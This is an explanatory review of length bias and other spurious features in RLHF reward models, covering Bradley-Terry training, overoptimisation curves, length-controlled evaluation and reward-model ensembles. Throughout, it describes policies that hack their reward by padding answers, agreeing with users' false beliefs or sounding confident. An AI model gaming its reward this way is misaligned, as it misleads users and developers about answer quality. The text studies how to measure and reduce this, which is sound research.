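# Length bias and other spurious features in reward models: ensembles, penalties and regularisation

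## How reward models are trained and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of responses, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons. The reward model then scores the much larger number of responses that a language model produces during its own training. People often favour the longer of two answers, the one with tidier formatting or the one that agrees with them, so a reward model trained on their choices gives higher scores to answers with these properties, whether or not the properties make the answers better. A language model trained to get a high score then learns to produce answers with these properties. Much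 of the research concerns length, which is the easiest of them to measure. Proposed remedies include combining several reward models, subtracting a penalty for length, keeping the language model close to its starting point, and changing the reward model's data, training or scores.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

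The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these labels to a score. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, a difference of 0.2 to 55%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of that preference.

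The reward model itself is usually a language model in which a layer that outputs one number takes the place of the layer that predicts the next word. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. The loss falls whenever the preferred response's score rises relative to its rival's, whatever feature of the text brings this about. If longer responses win slightly more often than they lose, and nothing else in the text accounts for it, a reward model that adds a little for each extra word has a lower loss than one that does not.

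The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding any quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt alone to r leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level for each prompt. This doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but the loss doesn't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another, which complicates any correlation of reward with length over a mixed set of prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a minimum or median over several reward models is meaningless if each model has its own constants, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

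### Best-of-n, RLHF and DPO

The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. It starts as a copy of a reference model, usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training. The policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

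Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. Developers use the penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses and its scores are less reliable outside that range. This does not establish how much the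 penalty helps against length bias.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put to use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with its responses reweighted, each by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the policy, as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model, and the quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. Leaving out the reward model does not leave out the biases of the data, since the implicit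 reward fits the same labels through the same loss.

### Spurious features and reward hacking

A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts preference in the training data without making the response better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by splitting the features of a response into core features, which alone determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. A model can learn to favour length because preferred answers are longer on average. It can also do so because longer answers tend to contain more of what people want, such as relevant detail, and the model attributes part of that preference to length. Both effects depend only on the distribution from which the preference pairs come, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them. The theory behind this claim covers DPO with log-linear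 policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features. Large neural networks satisfy that assumption only loosely.

Length is rarely a purely spurious feature. A summary that covers more of the original is often better, and some questions need long answers. Length bias arises when a reward model gives longer answers more credit than their content merits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noticed this early, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

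In the common usage that Eisenstein and colleagues describe, a policy hacks its reward when it gains reward through the reward model's errors instead of through better responses. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy must lead to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say a policy hacks the reward when its true reward falls below that of the base policy it started from. A policy that becomes twice as wordy and slightly more helpful would count as reward hacking in the common usage but not under their definition. Much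 of what researchers report about length is of this milder kind.

### How a slight preference becomes a large one

Suppose that labellers who face two equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, choose the longer one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns this preference into a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reference model produces the two answers equally often, optimising with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², about 7.4, so the policy gives it 88% of the time. With β = 0.05 the share is 98%. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so with n = 4 it returns the longer answer 94% of the time, and would do so even if the gap were 0.01. Real answers also differ in quality, and a quality difference worth more than 0.2 in reward outweighs the extra words, so the full effect appears only when the answers are close in quality.

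So far the policy has only chosen between lengths that appear in the data. Suppose instead that the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and that the reward model adds 0.002 per word, the same slope as before, with no limit. The optimal policy's answer lengths then follow the same bell curve, shifted towards longer answers.

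| KL coefficient β | Mean length (words) | KL divergence (nats) | Predicted preference over a 200-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 300 | 2 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 450 | 12.5 | 62% |

In the last row, the average answer is five standard deviations longer than the reference model's, a length the reference model would reach about once in 3.5 million answers. No labeller has compared answers this long. The reward model predicts a 62% preference for them only because it extrapolates a line fitted to much shorter texts. Actual readers may have lost patience 200 words earlier.

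*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general rule of which this is an instance. The paper studies agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its theorem holds for any bounded property of a response. Optimisation makes the property more common exactly when, among the reference model's responses to the prompt, it correlates positively with exp(r/β). For a property that a response either has or lacks, the test under weak optimisation is whether responses with the property have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction that the averages suggest. The size of the shift also depends on how much the reference model's responses vary in the property, so optimisation can do little to spread one that they almost always or almost never have. A similar rule holds for best-of-n, with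 a power of the response's rank in place of the exponential.

### Overoptimisation and its curves

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained summarisation policies with different strengths of KL penalty and asked human labellers to compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

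Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labellers with a reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates that shortfall.

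Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The length example suggests why the square root is a convenient scale, since there both the mean length and the reward model's score rise in direct proportion to d. For best-of-n they computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000. The gain in gold reward followed two curves:

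- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. α describes how fast the gain grows at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than at the start. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Both formulas are empirical fits, not derived from theory, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given gain or loss,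 so d cannot be used to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extrapolation. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy moves to lengths at which longer answers are not better. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, each further gain in the score would bring a smaller but still positive gain in gold reward.

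The gold set-up can miss length bias. It measures the gap between two reward models but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. If the gold model itself over-rewards length, a long-winded policy scores well on both models and the curve shows no decline.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters,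 and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √log M with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well. By the leading term alone, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

In these tests, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already produced, without training a policy or using human labels. Their labels, like those of Gao and colleagues, depend only on the gold reward, so the proxy's errors come from scarce data, noise and limited capacity. When human labellers share a preference for longer answers, however, more labels make the reward model learn that preference more accurately.

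## How strongly length drives learned rewards

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, but most of them dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. They used reward models and policies based on Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three sets of preference pairs:

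- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, with labels from people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote. One prompt asked for a helpful reply and another for an unhelpful one, and the label follows from the prompt.

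### Reward gains at equal length

To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers of the reference model and of the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). In each bucket they subtracted the reference model's average reward from the policy's. They called the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, the non-length reward gain. Suppose that answers of 100 tokens score 1 and answers of 200 tokens score 2, whichever model writes them. If the reference model mostly writes short answers and the policy mostly writes long ones, the average reward rises by almost 1, but the non-length gain is zero.

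| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the policy's gain came from writing more. However, few of its answers were as short as the reference model's, so the comparison rests on a small overlap in length, as it does on Stack. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a ceiling, since generation stopped at 256 tokens and its answers already averaged 203. The measure also counts any useful content in the extra words as an effect of length, so it overstates the effect of length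 alone.

In a second experiment, they discarded the learned reward model and trained the policy with a reward that depended on length alone:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

This reward peaks when the answer has L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm, which simulates 12 annotators with OpenAI models, compared the policy's answers with the reference model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with mean lengths in brackets.

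| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 reference answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, so the learned reward models added little beyond what a word count and a KL penalty provide. A preference for long answers in the simulated annotator could explain only part of this result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave more words than PPO with the length reward but a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty makes the difference, because repetition and padding are improbable under the reference model and lengthening an answer with description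 therefore incurs a smaller penalty.

### How a reward model comes to rely on length

The labels in these datasets only mildly favour longer answers, which are preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But when Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the dataset whose labels favour length least had the strongest correlation.

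Its reward model was also the least accurate, matching 61.5% of held-out labels, against 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference between the preferred and the other answer in each training pair over five epochs (passes through the data) to find out what the models were learning. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it confidently ranked incorrectly. Length is an easy feature to learn, and when the model learns little from the rest of the data, a small number of easy pairs can dominate its scores.

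A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate. DPO also lengthened the answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. Singhal and colleagues found no remedy that worked on all three datasets.

The direction of the bias depends on what the labels reward. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels gave scores that correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and PPO with this model did not make answers longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless, which may explain the negative correlation.

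### Length and information

Some of the reward for length may be deserved. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

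In one test, GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and then judged each one against its ordinary answer. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of loosely related detail also lost. Answers prompted to be thorough beat the ordinary ones, while answers prompted to be brief lost to them. Human judges agreed on these last two results, preferring the thorough answer to the ordinary one 61.6% of the time and the brief answer only 10.8% of the time.

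Hu and colleagues also scored these answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. The human judges ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone does not establish a length bias, although Hu and colleagues present it as one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the human win rates correspond to a reward 2.1 lower for the concise answer than for the ordinary one, and 0.5 higher for the detailed answer. The average differences across the ten reward models were 2.1 lower and 0.9 higher. The models' reward scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but any excess reward for length seems to lie between the ordinary and detailed answers.

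Zero correlation between reward and length is therefore a poor goal for open-ended prompts. If longer answers contain more of what users asked for, even a perfect reward model will show a positive correlation, and a correction that forces it to zero will undervalue detail. The decomposition into desirability and information implies a narrower goal of giving the same reward to answers that match on both, whatever their lengths.

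That goal is hard to test because conditional entropy rises with word count. People also don't always prefer more information. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to say whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. The decomposition describes what judges reward but doesn't establish whether they should reward it.

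### What the measures miss

Singhal and colleagues used the accuracy of always picking the longer answer, which describes a dataset and not a reward model. A reward model trained on data where this accuracy is 50%, meaning that length does not predict the label, can still favour length. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD pairs by length, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

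Pooled correlation measures how length and reward vary together across answers to all prompts. It can appear even when length and reward are unrelated among answers to the same prompt, because essay prompts get longer answers than yes-or-no questions and reward levels are not comparable across prompts. Within-prompt correlation avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n does. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured both for five reward models on prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

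The within-prompt correlation between length and reward may still partly reflect quality, since the longer of two answers to a prompt may be the better one. When correlations are averaged across prompts, positive values can cancel negative ones. A correlation also doesn't measure how much reward an extra word adds, or what happens at lengths the sampled answers never reach.

Other measures assess the finished language model. AlpacaEval reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline, also GPT-4. This win rate is easy to raise by writing more. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. They therefore fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices.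 The probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((len_m − len_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's choice between these two models. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of the instruction, which affects models to different degrees ψ. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

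The correction narrowed the range for the concise and detailed prompts to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The regression includes a weak penalty on φ to guard against developers cutting short the answers a model does badly on so that the regression attributes the losses to shortness and removes them from the score.

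Hu and colleagues found that length control moved scores away from human judgement when the same model answered under different instructions. When GPT-4 was asked to be concise, its win rate was 10.8% according to people, 16.0% according to the uncorrected judge and 35.2% after length control. When the prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic, the figures were 66.7%, 70.2% and 49.4%. The regression removes the whole effect of length, including the part that comes from useful information. People may favour length too, so their votes are an imperfect standard, but the gap for the concise answers is large.

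*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can estimate the effect of length reliably only if each model gives both some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no evidence of how it would fare at equal length.

Hu and colleagues match answers by length before comparing them, so they don't need the regression. For every instruction they prepared five reference answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each model's answer with the reference in the same band. The judge's win rates were then within about one percentage point of those from human judgements on the same pairs. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Against the ordinary AlpacaEval reference, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and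 8.3 points for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At matched length the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained, compared with only 2% on WebGPT, although the WebGPT figure is based on a reward model's scores rather than a judge's preferences.

### Five reward models in 2026

Fein and colleagues came closer to testing length with content held fixed. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they prepared an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a longer rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the short and long correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

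Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose Llama-based member led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. The fourth model comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth dates from 2023 and is based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. The table also gives each model's correlation between reward and length, both pooled over RewardBench 2 and within prompts that each have 64 sampled answers.

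| Reward model | Short correct beats incorrect | Long correct beats incorrect | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
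| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards longer solutions. It did no better than chance at scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones of similar length, but it scored the correct one higher 84% of the time when that solution was long. The four newer models favour shorter solutions, and lengthening a correct solution lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbosity. However, a language model with 8 billion parameters wrote the longer versions, and if it introduced mistakes or confusing padding, part of the penalty is justified.

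The measures differ most for the AllenAI model. Its rewards rise with length in the pooled data, fall slightly with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt and hardly vary with length among sampled GSM8K solutions, yet it penalised the long rewrites most. Ordinary samples are probably seldom nearly three times as long as one another, so correlations among them can miss a bias that appears only in much longer answers. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that this model needed a stronger length penalty, which could worsen its performance on these problems.

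### Formatting, agreement, confidence and style

Formatting affects rewards about as much as length does. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) divided the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by whether the preferred answer had more or less of a feature than its rival. FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, was right on 93% of pairs when the preferred answer had more paragraphs and 76% when it had fewer. The figures were 91% and 71% for exclamation marks, and 95% and 78% for length. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, since the pairs were not matched in other respects.

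The RM-Bench benchmark tests this more directly by varying the style of the answers. On its easy split, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, the three reward models that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored between 87% and 93%. On the hard split, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, they scored between 46% and 52%, which is close to chance. Size had not solved the problem, since the best of the three models has 70 billion parameters.

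Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, on questions that each reward model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the five models favoured the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. When the suggestion was correct, the newer models favoured the agreeing answer in 84% to nearly 100% of cases, but DeBERTa did so in only 60%, slightly less often than when the suggestion was wrong.

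A confident tone also raises the reward. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" at the start of correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking them above incorrect ones fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in fewer than 6% of cases, although hedging should count in a wrong answer's favour. Accuracy on the same problems also varied with the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 8 to 17 percentage points for the newer models and 28 for DeBERTa.

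Finally, Fein and colleagues examined whether rewards depend on how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model, relative to the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis does not control for quality, so responses in that style may have scored higher partly because they were better. Fein and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned the style from preference data in which a few model families wrote many of the responses.

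## Ensembles of reward models

Fein and colleagues found that reward models can differ even in the direction of their length bias. If reward models err in different ways, an answer that one scores far too high will usually get a more accurate score from the others. Developers can therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into a single reward for best-of-n sampling or RLHF.

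In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the average of an ensemble of reward predictors to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The predictors were trained on people's comparisons of short video clips. In 2023, two studies tested ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models and reached different conclusions about how well they work.

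### Building an ensemble

An ensemble helps only if its members differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each predictor on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the data, because training on less data makes each model worse. They varied only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training pairs.

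Eisenstein and colleagues also pretrained the underlying language model five times from different seeds, which changed both its initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. A pretrain ensemble consists of reward models built on these five language models, while a fine-tune ensemble consists of reward models that share one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

Scoring an answer with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one, and a pretrain ensemble also needs five rounds of pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a less compute-intensive design, in which several output layers share one language model and the lowest of their scores is the reward.

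### Putting the scores on a common scale

Separately trained reward models can differ in the average level and the range of their scores. Without a correction, the model with the widest range has the most influence on the mean, and the model with the lowest average supplies most of the minima. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale the raw score s_j of each model j as

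r_j(x, y) = (s_j(x, y) − μ_j) / τ_j,

where μ_j and τ_j are constants, such as the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores on a separate set of answers.

Subtracting one constant from each model's scores is not enough to make them comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a different constant undetermined for every prompt. Suppose two reward models score answers A and B to the same prompt. The first model gives them 1 and 2, and the second gives them 6 and 5. If the ensemble uses the minimum score for each answer, A gets 1 and B gets 2, so B wins and the second model has no influence. But if 5 points of the second model's scores are only its constant for this prompt, subtracting them leaves 1 for A and 0 for B. The minimum is then 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins.

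The constant also distorts the disagreement between the models. Before the correction they seem to disagree more about A, and afterwards they agree about A and disagree about B. The mean is safer in this respect because the constant adds the same amount to every answer to the prompt, so the mean ranks A and B equally before and after the correction.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix these constants during training by adding a loss term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Its weight is only 0.01, so it has little effect on the differences between rewards. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free constant and don't need it.

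### Combining the scores

The two studies from 2023 tested four kinds of rule for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward R:

- Mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k.
- Median: R is the middle score when the scores are in order of size.
- Minimum, or worst case: R = min(r₁, …, r_k).
- Mean minus spread: R = mean − λ · spread, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the standard deviation as the spread, with λ = 1. Coste and colleagues used the variance, with λ = 0.5 in their main best-of-n tests. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, it gives a milder penalty for small disagreements and a harsher one for large disagreements. It is also more sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance.

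The following example applies the rules to three answers to one prompt, each scored by five reward models. Answer A is good and concise. Answer B is off-topic, but the fourth model mistakenly gives it a very high score. Answer C is answer A with padding, and every model scores it 0.4 higher than A.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
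|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concise | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| B: off-topic | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 3.6, 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| C: padded | 1.3, 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.39 |

Between A and B, the mean selects the off-topic answer and every other rule selects the good one. If C is also available, every rule selects C. The models disagree no more about C than about A, so a penalty for disagreement does not favour A. Eisenstein and colleagues give real examples of both errors: an off-topic reply that one reward model scored highly, and a wordy reply that missed the question but that every model scored positively.

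Conservative rules can also do harm. When an ensemble uses the lowest of its models' scores, a single model that undervalues a good answer is enough to get it rejected, and this becomes more likely as the ensemble grows.

### Tests against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in the gold-reward set-up of Gao and colleagues. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Because human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each ensemble had five members, all built on the same pretrained model.

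The best-of-n experiments with the 44-million-parameter models went up to n = 12,500. With clean labels, using an ensemble gave a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average from using its members individually. With noisy labels, it was up to about 75% higher. Ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label, but those that used the mean did when the labels were noisy.

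Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where zero is on the scale. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer above a single model's in about 58% of comparisons under all three rules. The decline under the mean had therefore made little difference by n = 12,500. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

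The choice of rule made more difference in PPO. With noisy labels, policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single reward models in 59% of comparisons with the smallest reward models and 63% with each of the two larger sizes. Policies trained on the mean won only 51% with the smallest reward models and 56% with the largest.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members may explain this. When the policy was trained on their mean score, the variance of their scores nearly tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones, because the policy was moving towards answers that some members scored much higher than others. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%.

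Without a KL penalty in PPO, even the conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, only delayed and reduced the fall in gold reward from overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the fall with no notable loss of performance, and the result held when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, 20 times as large, and its final gold reward was significantly lower. Part of the ensemble's advantage in PPO is thus that it allows a much weaker KL penalty.

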